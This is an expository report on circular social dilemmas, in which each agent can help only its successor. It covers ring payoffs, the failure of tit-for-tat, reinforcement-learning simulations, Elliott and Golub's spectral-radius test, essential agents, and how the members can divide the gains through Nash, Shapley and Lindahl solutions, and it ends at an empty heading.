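# Circular dilemmas of cooperation among three or more agents

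## What a circular dilemma is

In a circular dilemma, three or more agents can each help the next one but not the one who helps them. Helping by itself leaves the helper worse off, yet all of them gain if everyone helps. The smallest case has three agents: A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A. The agents may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. According to Sigmund's *The basis of morality* (2015), the biologist Richard Alexander described this three-member ring in 1987 as one form reciprocity might take in human societies.

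An agent's predecessor is the one that can help it, and its successor is the one it can help, so A's predecessor is C and its successor is B. When every agent in such a ring helps its successor, the result is a cycle of help. An agent defects if it could help its successor but doesn't. Suppose helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3 (in general, a cost c and a larger benefit b). Three agents with two choices each can produce eight outcomes, and five of these are enough to show the problem.

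| Who helps | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B and C; A defects | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| A and B; C defects | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only A | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gains 3 if C helps and loses 1 if A itself helps, so A controls only the loss. If C helps, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by helping. If C defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by helping. A is always 1 better off defecting, and B's choice doesn't affect A's payoff. Game theorists call defecting a dominant choice because it is best whatever the others do. It is also dominant for B and C, so in a single round three self-interested agents all defect and get 0, when each could have had 2 if all had helped.

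### The two-person dilemma and its usual remedy

With two agents instead of three, this is the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in the theory of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Keeping the cap is the dominant choice for both, though both would be happier after a swap. In this report, two agents who help each other get 2 each, two who defect get 0 each, and if only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

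Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Moving from mutual defection to mutual help would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The same is true in the ring, where universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round and universal help is a Pareto improvement on it.

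Bill and Rose can see the bargain they need, one cap for the other, even if each doubts that the other will deliver. A and B have no such bargain to make, because B's help does not benefit A. If they agreed that both would help while C stayed out, A would lose 1 and get nothing in return, while B would end up with 2, so A has no reason to agree. The same holds for B with C and for C with A. Without side payments (money or anything else of value given in return for help), the smallest agreement that leaves all its parties better off has to include all three.

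Repetition is the best-known remedy for the two-person game. An agent playing tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous round. Defecting once against such an agent gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, when the agent withholds its help, so defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a next round is below one in three. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made the strategy famous with computer simulations of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Sigmund recounts that selection led to the emergence of tit-for-tat in these simulations. Repetition doesn't help if both players know which round is the last, because they then have no reason to help in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

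Tit-for-tat requires agents to return help directly to whoever gave it, which is impossible in a ring. A can help only B, and B cannot help A. If A, B and C all apply the rule literally, each helps in the first round, receives no help from the agent it helped, and stops helping from the second round on.

The reason is that a defection harms one agent, and only a different agent can retaliate. When A defects, B's payoff falls from 2 to −1, but B has no way to retaliate against A. C could retaliate by no longer helping A, but C has lost nothing, since it still received its 3 from B. In the two-person game, the injured party can retaliate, and tit-for-tat depends on that.

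A simulation in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters in practice. Four software agents, each confined to its own room in a simple video-game world, collect coloured coins. An agent earns 2 whenever any agent picks up a coin of its colour and loses 1 whenever it picks up a coin of another colour. The experimenters choose which colours appear in each room, which determines who can help whom. In one layout the agents formed two pairs, each agent finding its partner's coins; in the other they formed a ring of four. Groups were scored on an index of their total reward per step. Agents that combined learned behaviour with ordinary tit-for-tat scored 64.1 in the paired layout but 5.8 in the ring, barely better than selfish learners. The selfish learners scored 2.5 in the pairs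 and 2.1 in the ring, and unconditional helpers scored 67.8 in both.

Le Gléau and colleagues also measured what a single agent gains by helping rather than defecting when all the others play tit-for-tat. The gain was 12.5 on the same scale in pairs but −18.0 in the ring, about what an agent loses by helping when the others are selfish. These are averages over only five runs, but the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

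The ring shape as such does no harm, provided some pairs can help each other directly. Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, in *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, placed agents in a circle where each could help the next agent and also the next but one. With four agents, the next but one is the agent directly opposite, who can help back, and ordinary tit-for-tat found these pairs and sustained a second-best cooperation. With six agents no two could help each other, and it failed completely. (The same group's remedy, a graph-based tit-for-tat, looks for whole cycles instead of partners.)

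### The four formal conditions

The running example treats help as a single yes-or-no act. In most real dealings help is a matter of degree and of conduct over time, and Le Gléau and colleagues wrote their definition of a "circular sequential social dilemma" for games of that kind. Write h(i, j) for how far agent i's conduct helps agent j, from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation, and G(k) for the total payoff that agent k can expect. The game contains a circular dilemma if, in some state of play, at least three distinct agents can be numbered round a ring so that four conditions hold for every agent k in it:

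1. The successor cannot help back: G(k) stays the same whatever the value of h(k+1, k).
2. Greed: G(k) rises with h(k−1, k), the help that k gets from its predecessor.
3. Fear: G(k) falls as h(k, k+1) rises, so helping one's successor is a cost, and a pure loss if no help arrives from behind.
4. Positive sum: for some levels of cooperation, ∂G(k)/∂h(k, k+1) + ∂G(k+1)/∂h(k, k+1) > 0. In words, a little more help from k costs k less than it brings to k+1.

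In the running example, G(k) = 3h(k−1, k) − h(k, k+1). The term h(k+1, k) does not appear. The payoff rises by 3 for each unit of help received and falls by 1 for each unit given, so the sum in the fourth condition is −1 + 3 = 2. If we drop the first condition and allow a ring of two, the other three conditions describe the ordinary two-person dilemma.

The label "greed" fits the second condition loosely, because that condition requires only that help be worth receiving. The third condition is the one that makes defecting advantageous. A more serious problem is that the fourth condition compares the giver's cost with the receiver's gain in a single act, not what each agent gives up with what that same agent receives. Suppose A's help costs A 5 and brings B 6, while each of the other two acts has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Each act's benefit exceeds its cost, so all four conditions hold.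 But if everyone helps, A gives up 5 and receives 3, so A would be better off if no one helped. A circular dilemma in the full sense, where every agent gains if all of them help, therefore requires a further condition.

The terminology is unsettled. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) constructs games for many players by placing a two-player dilemma on the links of a network. Its "cyclical" game is a ring of the kind described here, in which each player's payoff depends on what one neighbour does. In its "circular" game, by contrast, every player interacts with every other, with nearer neighbours counting for more, so any two players can respond to each other directly.

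### How surpluses create a ring

Nobody has to design such a structure. Le Gléau and colleagues give the example of agents who hold stocks of different items (electricity or network capacity would do) and value each further unit of an item less than the one before: 4 for the first, 3 for the second, then 2, then 1. Their version has four agents. Three are enough, with these holdings:

| | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
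|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A's fourth X is worth 1 to A but would be worth 2 to B, who has only two. In the same way, B can give a Y to C, and C can give a Z to A. If all three give, each ends up with three each of X, Y and Z and is better off by 1. An agent that gives but receives nothing loses 1, and one that receives but keeps its own surplus gains 2, so greed and fear are both reasons not to give.

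A and B cannot reach this result between themselves. Moving one X from A to B is the only transfer between them that raises their combined value, and it raises it by only 1. Since items are indivisible and all values are whole numbers, any swap that makes one of them better off leaves the other no better off.

B could still give A a Z, but A would value it at 2 and B would lose 2, so the transfer would create no surplus. "Cannot help back" therefore has a weaker sense in this example than in the first formal condition, which requires that B be unable to affect A's payoff at all. The weaker sense is probably more common outside the laboratory, and it is enough to rule out a bargain that benefits both parties.

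Economists have long known this obstacle as the lack of a "double coincidence". Jevons used the term in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), where he observed that barter requires two people who each have what the other wants. In his example, a hunter has plenty of game and needs arms, but the people who own arms may already have all the game they can use. Starr (1972), in *The Structure of Exchange in Barter and Monetary Economies*, illustrated the difficulty with three traders and three goods of equal price. The first trader lacks good 1 and has a spare unit of good 3, the second lacks good 2 and has a spare good 1, and the third lacks good 3 and has a spare good 2. Each trader lacks a good that another has to spare, but no two of them can make an exchange acceptable to both.

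Starr then showed that trade at equilibrium prices can always meet any two of the following requirements, but in general not all three: every delivery is paid for on the spot with goods of equal value, nobody accepts goods they do not want, and everybody ends up satisfied. If the traders give up the second requirement, goods can pass through the hands of people who have no use for them. For example, the second trader accepts an unwanted unit of good 3 and passes it on to the third. This works for goods but not for an afternoon's labour or a favour, which the recipient cannot pass on, and this limitation is part of the case for money. If the traders give up the first requirement instead, each delivers to whoever is in need and trusts that a delivery will come from elsewhere. Starr thought this cycle of help "unsatisfactory in a world of deceit, forgetfulness, and (honest) mistakes in arithmetic".

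### Neighbouring situations

Rock-paper-scissors also has a cycle, but it runs among the options (rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock) rather than among the players. One player's win is the other's loss, so no change of outcome would benefit both, and they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Cyclic preferences in general also run among options rather than players, as when a committee's majorities favour x over y, y over z and z over x.

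An open chain, in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps nobody, is easy to mistake for a ring. With the usual numbers, where an agent loses 1 by helping and gains 3 by being helped, A ends with −1, B with 2 and C with 3. The total of 4 is better than nothing, but A is worse off, and no promise among the three will change that unless somebody compensates A. Sigmund gives the example of holding a door for the next person after somebody has held it for us. He remarks that passing help on in this way, which also occurs in economic experiments, seems harder to explain in theory than helping those with a good reputation. The chain becomes a ring if C also helps A, but B may have no way of telling whether C does, because B receives help from A and gives help to C in both cases.

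The third related game is the public goods game, which most research on cooperation in groups has studied. Each player may put something into a common pot, the organiser multiplies the contents, and everyone takes an equal share whether or not they contributed. If three players each contribute 1 and the pot doubles, each nets 1. If A keeps its money, A nets 4/3 and the other two net 1/3 each. Defection is dominant here too. However, A's defection harms B and C equally, and if either responds by no longer contributing, it punishes A and the innocent player equally. In the ring, B loses 3 when A defects and C loses nothing, and C can withhold help from A without directly affecting anyone else.

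The sociologists Toshio Yamagishi and Karen Cook compared the two arrangements in 1993. AcaWiki's *Generalized exchange and social dilemmas*, a summary of their paper, likens the pot to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and the ring to an assurance game, in which each player prefers to help as long as the others do. The assurance game does not fit a single round with the payoffs above, where defecting beats helping even when everyone else helps. It fits repeated play better, because an agent that stops helping its successor may lose its own predecessor's help some rounds later.

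## When a cycle of help can benefit all its members

Suppose A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. A loses 5 by helping and B gains 6, while B and C each lose 1 by helping and give the recipient 3. If everyone helps in full, A ends up 2 worse off. If A can instead do two fifths of its job, it loses 2 and B gains 2.4. With B and C still helping in full, A then comes out 1 ahead, B 1.4 and C 2. Whether a cycle can benefit all its members therefore depends on how much each of them helps, as well as on how much each act takes from the helper and gives the recipient.

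*A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2019) gives a general test for whether there are amounts of help that would benefit every agent. The test applies to rings and to more complex patterns in which some agents can help several others.

### Three towns

In the working-paper version, Elliott and Golub (2018) introduce the test with three towns, X, Y and Z, ordered from west to east. The wind blows eastward, so each town's smoke drifts over the towns to its east. A river flows westward from Z to X and bypasses Y, so Z's water pollution reaches only X. Each town has already made the pollution cuts that were worth making for its own sake. It can cut further by forgoing some production, at a net cost to itself of one dollar per unit of pollution.

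X can thus help Y and Z, Y can help Z, and Z can help X. X and Z could strike a deal between themselves. Y could not strike one with either, since it can do nothing for X and Z can do nothing for it. For illustration, suppose that one more dollar of effort by each town is worth the following to the others:

| | Effort by X | Effort by Y | Effort by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to X | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
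| Gain to Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain to Z | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

X and Z cannot both gain from a deal between themselves. If X spends 1, Z gains 0.5, and even if Z spends all of that on helping X, X gets back only 0.75. If Y joins the agreement, all three can gain. X spends 1, which gives Y and Z 0.5 each. Y spends 0.4 on helping Z, which gives Z another 0.8, and keeps 0.1. Z now has 1.3, spends 1 on helping X, and keeps 0.3. X receives 1.5, a net gain of 0.5.

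The table is a benefits matrix. Its general entry, for two different agents i and j, is

B(i, j) = (∂u(i)/∂a(j)) / (−∂u(i)/∂a(i)),

where u(i) is agent i's payoff and a(j) is agent j's effort. The numerator is what i gains from a little more effort by j, and the denominator is what a little more effort of its own costs i. The ratio is therefore the number of units of its own effort that i would put in to obtain one more unit of j's. The diagonal entries are 0.

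Each agent's gains are in units of that agent's own cost, so the matrix doesn't require comparing one agent's welfare with another's. If X's leaders count in dollars, the entries are the same whether Y's leaders count in dollars or votes.

### Passing benefits forward

In slides on the paper, Elliott and Golub (2016) use two agents to show how such a table determines whether both can gain. Agent 1 gains 8 from each unit of agent 2's effort, while agent 2 gains only 0.2 from each unit of agent 1's. Agent 1 first spends 1 on effort. Agent 2 gains 0.2 and spends all of it on effort in return, which gives agent 1 a gain of 1.6. This is 0.6 more than agent 1 spent, so agent 2 could keep a little of its 0.2 and both would gain. If we replace the 8 with a 3, agent 1 gets back only 0.6, which is 0.4 less than it spent. Spending more doesn't help, because the return grows in proportion. Both agents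 can gain if and only if the product of the two entries exceeds 1, and here the product is 1.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

With more agents, benefits can travel by several routes at once. A single product no longer covers all these routes, but the spectral radius of the benefits matrix does. Multiplying the benefits matrix B by a list of everybody's efforts gives a list of what everybody receives. For one particular mix of efforts d, each agent receives the same multiple ρ of what it puts in, so Bd = ρd, and this multiple is the spectral radius. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on matrices without negative entries, guarantees that such a mix exists and that every effort in it is positive, provided that benefits connect the whole group. For the three towns, ρ is about 1.36.

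Elliott and Golub's Proposition 1 shows that a Pareto improvement on zero effort exists if and only if the spectral radius exceeds 1.

One half of the proof uses the passing forward just described, with every agent doing it at once. If each agent i makes a small effort proportional to d(i), it gives up d(i) and receives ρd(i). Its net gain is (ρ − 1)d(i), which is positive for every agent if ρ exceeds 1.

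The other half has to show that no mix of efforts benefits everyone when ρ is 1 or less. For a connected group, the same theorem supplies a positive weight for each agent such that, whatever efforts the agents make, the weighted sum of what they receive is ρ times the weighted sum of what they spend. If ρ is at most 1, the weighted sum of net gains cannot be positive, so if anybody gains, somebody else must lose. If small efforts cannot benefit everyone, larger ones cannot either, because Elliott and Golub assume that payoffs are concave, which means that returns never rise as efforts grow.

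By the same proposition, once every agent is making some effort, the outcome is Pareto efficient (no agent can gain without another losing) exactly when the radius of the matrix at that point equals 1. In an example from the slides, agent 1's payoff is a₂ − a₁²/2 and agent 2's is a₁ − a₂², so each additional unit of effort reduces an agent's own payoff by more than the last. The radius is 1/√(2a₁a₂). At efforts of 0.5 each, it is about 1.41, and the payoffs are 0.375 and 0.25. If agent 1 raises its effort to 3/4 and agent 2 to 2/3, the payoffs rise to about 0.385 and 0.306 and the radius falls to 1, so the outcome is efficient. If the radius were below 1, both agents could gain by reducing their efforts.

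If the pattern of help contains no cycle, the radius is 0, and at least one agent that makes an effort must go uncompensated. Any agent that makes an effort ends up worse off unless it gets help from another agent that makes an effort. That second agent needs a helper too, and so on backwards. In a finite group, this sequence must either stop at an agent that gives help but receives none, or return to an earlier agent, which makes a cycle. If A helps B and B helps C, the sequence stops at A. Larger benefits to B and C don't compensate A, because none of those benefits get back to A.

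### The product rule for a single ring

For a single ring the spectral radius has a simple formula. Write k₁ for what a unit of agent 1's effort is worth to agent 2, k₂ for what a unit of agent 2's is worth to agent 3, and so on up to kₙ, which is what a unit of agent n's is worth to agent 1. We want efforts e₁ to eₙ that give every agent the same return ρ:

k₁e₁ = ρe₂, k₂e₂ = ρe₃, …, kₙeₙ = ρe₁.

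If we multiply these equations together, each effort appears once on either side and cancels. What remains is k₁k₂…kₙ = ρⁿ, so

ρ = (k₁k₂…kₙ)^(1/n).

The radius is the geometric mean of the benefit-cost ratios, and it exceeds 1 if and only if their product does. In the running example, each of the three ratios is 3, so the product is 27 and the radius is 3.

Suppose the ratios are unequal, so that each euro of effort by A is worth 3 euros to B, each euro by B is worth 0.80 euros to C, and each euro by C is worth 2 euros to A. The product of the ratios is 4.8 and the spectral radius is about 1.69, so some mix of efforts benefits all three. Equal efforts leave C worse off, as the first row of the table shows.

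| Efforts of A, B and C | A nets | B nets | C nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1, 2, 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 1, 1.78, 0.84 | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 2.49 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

In the second row B works twice as hard. C now receives 1.6, spends 1.2 of it on A and keeps 0.4. The total is 2.8 in both rows, so the larger efforts only move some of B's gain to C and A.

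The third row is the mix in which everyone earns the same return, about 1.69 euros for each euro spent. Elliott and Golub prove that only one mix gives everyone an equal return. The spectral radius is the highest return that all the agents can earn at once, as well as a test of whether they can all benefit. Many other mixes also leave everyone better off, and which one the agents choose depends on bargaining. Elliott and Golub single out the "Lindahl outcomes", which imitate a market in help.

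C gains only 0.8 from each unit of effort B spends, so 0.2 is lost. But without B's help, C has no reason to help A, A then has no reason to help B, and all the gains disappear. B has no other way to reward C. If A spends 1, B must spend at least 0.625 for everyone to break even, because C must receive at least 0.5 to cover the help that makes up for what A spent.

This also shows that the fourth formal condition for a circular dilemma, that each act produce a greater gain than loss, is stricter than necessary when help is divisible. A ring can still benefit all its members when one act fails this condition, if the other acts make up the loss.

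### Weak links and larger totals

Elliott and Golub observe that a single weak link greatly lowers the value of a whole cycle. The ratios multiply. B can pass on only part of what it receives from A, and C only part of what it receives from B, so a poor conversion anywhere shrinks everything that comes after it. In the ring just described, the weak link is 0.8 and the other two ratios multiply to 6, so mutual gain is possible as long as the weak link stays above 1/6. If it fell to 0.1, the product would be 0.6 and no mix of efforts could benefit all the members.

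A ring with benefit-to-cost ratios of 3, 3 and 0.1 fails the test because their product is 0.9, which is less than 1. A ring with three ratios of 1.1 passes, with a product of 1.331. Yet if each agent spends 1 euro, the failing ring produces a total surplus of 3.1 euros and the passing ring only 0.3. In the failing ring, one agent receives only 0.1 euros and would have to spend far more than that to keep the others helping.

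A planner who counted every euro equally would look for the larger total. The planner would add up each agent's column in the matrix to see whether a unit of that agent's effort brings the others, taken together, more than it costs. In the ring of 3, 0.8 and 2, the planner would have A and C work and B do nothing, as in the last row of the table above. The total would rise to 3, but C would lose 1. C has no reason to accept that unless somebody pays it, and B, who nets 3, could easily do so if side payments were possible. Without side payments, the agents have to compensate each other with help, and the best they can do is a lower total with three willing participants.

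The column sums show whether everyone can gain only when they are all above 1 or all below 1. If every agent's effort brings the others more than the agent loses by making it, the spectral radius exceeds 1 and everyone can gain. If every agent's effort brings the others less than the agent loses, the radius is below 1 and, starting from zero effort, they can't all gain. When some sums are above 1 and others below, Elliott and Golub find no simple relation between the column sums and the spectral radius. The rings with weak links of 0.8 and 0.1 both have such mixed sums, but the radius exceeds 1 in only one of them.

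Balance therefore matters more than the size of the largest benefits. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, notes that cooperation has less scope when the agents who could do most for others seldom benefit from anyone else's efforts. Such a group may gain more by recruiting someone who can help its most productive member than by recruiting another productive one.

### Essential agents

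Elliott and Golub call an agent essential if the group's spectral radius is above 1 with that agent and below 1 without it. Every member of a simple ring that pays is essential, since removing anyone leaves an open chain. In richer patterns the essential agents can be hard to guess. This is their example with four agents:

| | Effort by 1 | Effort by 2 | Effort by 3 | Effort by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
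| Gain to 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Gain to 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Gain to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gain to 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Agent 3 looks like the one to keep: a unit of its effort is worth 7 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. Agent 4 brings nobody more than 0.5. But agent 4 is the only one from whom agent 3 gets anything, and the only one that agent 2 can help. Every cycle runs through it. To find out who is essential, we can remove the agents one at a time:

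| Agent absent | Best remaining cycle | Product | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 helps 3, 3 helps 2, 2 helps 4 | 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 4 helps 3, 3 helps 1, 1 helps 4 | 0.5 × 7 × 0.5 = 1.75 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 4 helps 1, 1 helps 2, 2 helps 4 | 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 4 | none | – | 0 |

The group can spare any of the first three agents, but not agent 4. Elliott and Golub describe agent 4 as conferring the smallest marginal benefits. This is true of each benefit taken separately, but agent 2 gives less in total, since it gives 0.5 to agent 4 and nothing to anyone else. Even so, an agent's direct contribution is a bad guide to whether the others can manage without it.

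An agent can be essential without belonging to every cycle. In the example of the three towns, X and Z still form a cycle if Y leaves, but its product is 0.75, which is too low for both of them to benefit, so Y is essential too.

The link between cycles and the spectral radius is exact. For any matrix M without negative entries,

r(M) = lim sup (as ℓ → ∞) of [trace(M^ℓ)]^(1/ℓ).

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the matrix M^ℓ, it adds up the products along all routes of ℓ steps that end where they began, and the ℓ-th root turns that sum into a return per step. In the running example there are three such routes of length 3, one from each starting point, each with a product of 27. They add up to 81, whose cube root is 4.33. At length 30 the figure is 3.11, and it approaches 3 as the routes lengthen. (No route of length 4 or 5 leads back to its start in a ring of three, so the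 trace is 0 at those lengths, which is why the formula needs the upper limit, lim sup, and not an ordinary one.)

Testing a network's largest eigenvalue against 1 predates Proposition 1. In their short summary of the paper, Elliott and Golub (2021) say its closest forerunner is a 2008 model by Ghosh and Mahdian, in which people on a social network benefit from their neighbours' charitable donations. The benefits in that model are strictly proportional to the donations, up to a cap on what each person can give. Elliott and Golub went further by showing that the result doesn't depend on such a special form.

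### Divisible effort, known benefits and binding agreements

The test assumes that agents can adjust their efforts by small amounts. If help is all or nothing and can be given only once, each agent has to compare everything it gives with everything it gets, and the ring of 3, 0.8 and 2 fails because C loses 0.2. Repetition can restore some of the flexibility. Over ten rounds, A could help in five, B in all ten and C in six, which are the proportions of the successful mix.

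A single matrix also requires that each agent's effort benefit all its recipients at once, rather than being divided among them. When X burns less coal, Y and Z both breathe cleaner air without any extra effort by X, so both benefits belong in the matrix. But if X has one free afternoon and can help only one of two friends, a matrix that included both benefits would overstate what the group can achieve. Elliott and Golub deal with agents who have several kinds of effort by writing a separate matrix for each kind. The problem does not arise in a simple ring, because each agent has only one successor. The mathematics extends to efforts that harm some of the other agents only if, roughly speaking, the benefits outweigh the harm.

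The agents must also know one another's benefits. Elliott and Golub assume complete information. Without it, C could claim that B's help is worth only 0.5 to it when it is really worth 0.8, in the hope of getting more help from B. Honest mistakes are also a problem, especially in long rings, because errors multiply along with the ratios. Ten links each worth 0.95 have a product of about 0.6. If everyone overestimates their link by 10%, the product appears to be about 1.55, and all ten could sign an agreement that cannot benefit them all.

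The strongest assumption is that the agents keep their word. Proposition 1 shows that a mutually beneficial arrangement exists, but each agent may still have an incentive to defect. With efforts of 1, 2 and 1.2, B nets 1; if B stopped while A carried on, B would net 3. Elliott and Golub say that some commitment is necessary, and that it might come from enforced rules or from the incentives that repeated dealings create. With repeated dealings, how patient the members must be depends on how they share the work, because an agent who puts in much effort and nets little has more to gain by stopping than one who puts in little and nets much.

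## How the members of a cycle divide the gains

Even if A, B and C can sign a binding agreement that rules out defection, they still have to settle how much each of them does. This is easy in the running example, because all three are in the same position and each nets 2 if everyone helps. In the ring with benefit-cost ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2, many combinations of effort leave everyone better off, and each member prefers a different one.

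Let x, y and z be the efforts of A, B and C, each at most 2. A nets 2z − x, B nets 3x − y and C nets 0.8y − z. Without an agreement, each nets 0.

### What the veto leaves open

In *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, Serrano (2004) calls a situation a "pure bargaining problem" if only the whole group can create a surplus. A ring without side payments is such a problem, so every member holds a veto.

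The core is the set of divisions that no group of any size could improve on for all its own members by acting alone. In a ring, it excludes only wasteful divisions and those that leave someone worse off than without an agreement, though in other settings it is often more restrictive. All of the following divisions belong to the core.

| Division | Efforts of A, B and C | A nets | B nets | C nets |
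|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 0.67, 2, 1.6 | 2.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for B | 2, 1.25, 1 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Best for C | 0.67, 2, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Most effort without a loser | 2, 2, 1.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Nash solution | 1.51, 2, 1.18 | 0.84 | 2.53 | 0.42 |

The fourth row has some theoretical support. Elliott and Golub report that one equilibrium in Ghosh and Mahdian's model of capped donations achieves the largest contributions possible without making anyone worse off. Applying that rule here would leave C with nothing. Serrano warns that the core has nothing to do with fairness, and the table illustrates this.

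### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed a way to pick a single division in 1950. (It is a different idea from the Nash equilibrium.) Ray and Vohra (2025) describe the procedure: subtract from each person's payoff what that person would get without agreement, then choose the feasible outcome with the largest product of these net gains. For the ring, we have to maximise

(2z − x)(3x − y)(0.8y − z).

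Doubling all three efforts doubles every gain, so the members should increase their efforts proportionally until one of them reaches the limit. B reaches it first, at y = 2. The other two efforts maximize the product of the gains when a small change in either one raises one member's gain by the same percentage as it lowers another's. If A works slightly more, B gains three times what A loses, so B's total gain must be three times A's. If C works slightly more, A gains twice what C loses, so A's total gain must be twice C's. If C's gain is t, then A's is 2t and B's is 6t. C's payoff then gives z = 1.6 − t, A's gives x = 3.2 − 4t, and B's gives 3(3.2 − 4t) − 2 = 6t. So t = 7.6/18, or about 0.42, which produces the last row of the table.

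The Nash solution gives B six times as much as C, but the split is equal when gains are converted at the rates at which the members can exchange them. While B is at its limit, the members can adjust the work of A and C to exchange one unit of A's gain for three of B's or half a unit of C's. At these rates, the total is always worth 2.53 units of A's gain, and each member gets a third of it. Changing the units used to measure C's gain would not change the chosen efforts. This is an advantage if the members' gains are not comparable, but a weakness if they are, because the method then takes no account of how much less C gets.

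Unlike the core and the Nash solution, the Shapley value in its basic form requires transferable value, meaning something like money that members can pass to one another at a constant worth. It gives each member the average of what that member adds to the group's total when the members join in random order. Adding money changes the game in the ring, because only A and C then work, as the planner wanted, and B pays for the help it gets. If all three measure value in euros, A's two units of help to B create a surplus of 4 and C's two units of help to A create 2. The Shapley value splits the surplus from each act equally between helper and recipient, so A gets 3 because it takes part in both acts, while B gets 2 and C gets 1.

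### Lindahl outcomes

The gains can also be divided as they would be in a market where each member buys help from its predecessor and can pay only with what it earns by helping its successor. Elliott and Golub call a set of efforts a Lindahl outcome if there are prices at which no member can afford a set of efforts it would like better. The prices are personalised, so if X's clean air benefits both Y and Z, each pays its own price for the same effort. The market need not exist, because the prices only serve to identify the division.

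With constant ratios and no limits on effort, no such prices exist. Raising the price of A's help improves the terms on which A works but worsens them for B, and these effects cancel around the ring. Whatever the prices, the three members' returns on a unit of work multiply to 4.8. At least one return must exceed 1, and a member with such a return would want to work without limit. The returns have to fall as efforts grow, until the spectral radius reaches 1. (A hard cap on effort also halts the growth, but the smooth condition given below no longer applies.)

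Suppose, then, that effort becomes more tiring, so that x units cost A x + x²/2, and likewise for B and C. The ratios start at 3, 0.8 and 2 as before, but another unit now costs 1 + x. Two solutions for this ring are:

| | Efforts of A, B and C | A nets | B nets | C nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl outcome | 0.63, 0.96, 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Nash solution | 0.61, 0.98, 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

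The Lindahl prices are 1 for a unit of A's effort, 0.65 for B's and 1.23 for C's. With each additional unit of effort, A can buy 0.81 units of C's effort, which are worth 1.63 to A. A therefore gains by working more until another unit of effort costs A 1.63, which happens at an effort of 0.63. The same calculation gives the efforts of B and C, and all three budgets balance.

We do not have to find the prices first. Elliott and Golub prove that a nonzero list of efforts a is a Lindahl outcome exactly when

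a = B(a)a,

where B(a) is the benefits matrix at those efforts. In words, each member's effort equals the sum of the others' efforts, weighted by how much that member values one more unit of each. For A the sum has one term: C's effort of 0.51 times 2/1.63, which is 0.63.

The same equation defines eigenvector centrality, a measure of importance in networks that gives a node a high score if it is connected to other high-scoring nodes. Here the equation relates a member's effort to what that member receives. B works hardest because A's help is so valuable to it, even though B's help is worth the least to its recipient.

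This also explains the advantage of recruiting someone who can help a productive member. Elliott and Golub consider a team of three in which member 3 helps both of the others. The team can admit one of three newcomers, each of whom would help a different member. All three members prefer the one who would help member 3. Member 1's payoff is 0.049 without a newcomer, 0.074 with one who helps member 1 and 0.076 with one who helps member 3. The extra help induces member 3 to work harder, which benefits the others.

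Elliott and Golub adapt a bargaining game to explain why real negotiators would arrive at a Lindahl outcome. One member proposes only the ratios of effort ("for every unit I do, you do three"). The others either veto the ratios or state the most they are willing to do at those ratios. If nobody vetoes, the smallest stated amount sets the scale for everyone. If someone does, the next member proposes after a delay. In every efficient equilibrium of this game, the members immediately agree on a Lindahl outcome.

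The Nash solution in the table above shows why. If all efforts grew by 1%, A and C would gain slightly and B would lose, so B would state a smaller amount and shrink the whole deal. At a Lindahl outcome, nobody wants to scale the efforts up or down.

This supports the Lindahl outcome only among efficient equilibria, and the game may also have inefficient ones. A second argument, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, covers all negotiating procedures whose every equilibrium is efficient and leaves nobody worse off, and whose results do not jump when preferences change slightly. With three or more members, Lindahl outcomes are the only ones that occur as equilibria under all of these procedures. Both arguments again assume complete information and binding agreements.

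Lindahl outcomes also lie in the core. This doesn't set them apart in a simple ring, but it matters in networks where some members could form a smaller cycle, as towns X and Z could if they helped each other enough. *A Network Centrality Approach to Coalitional Stability* (Elliott and Golub, 2012) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a Lindahl outcome in repeated play without any group gaining by leaving together. This result relies on the threat that everyone else will stop helping for good if a group leaves, so X and Z would have to believe that Y would do so.

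### When two agents can close the same cycle

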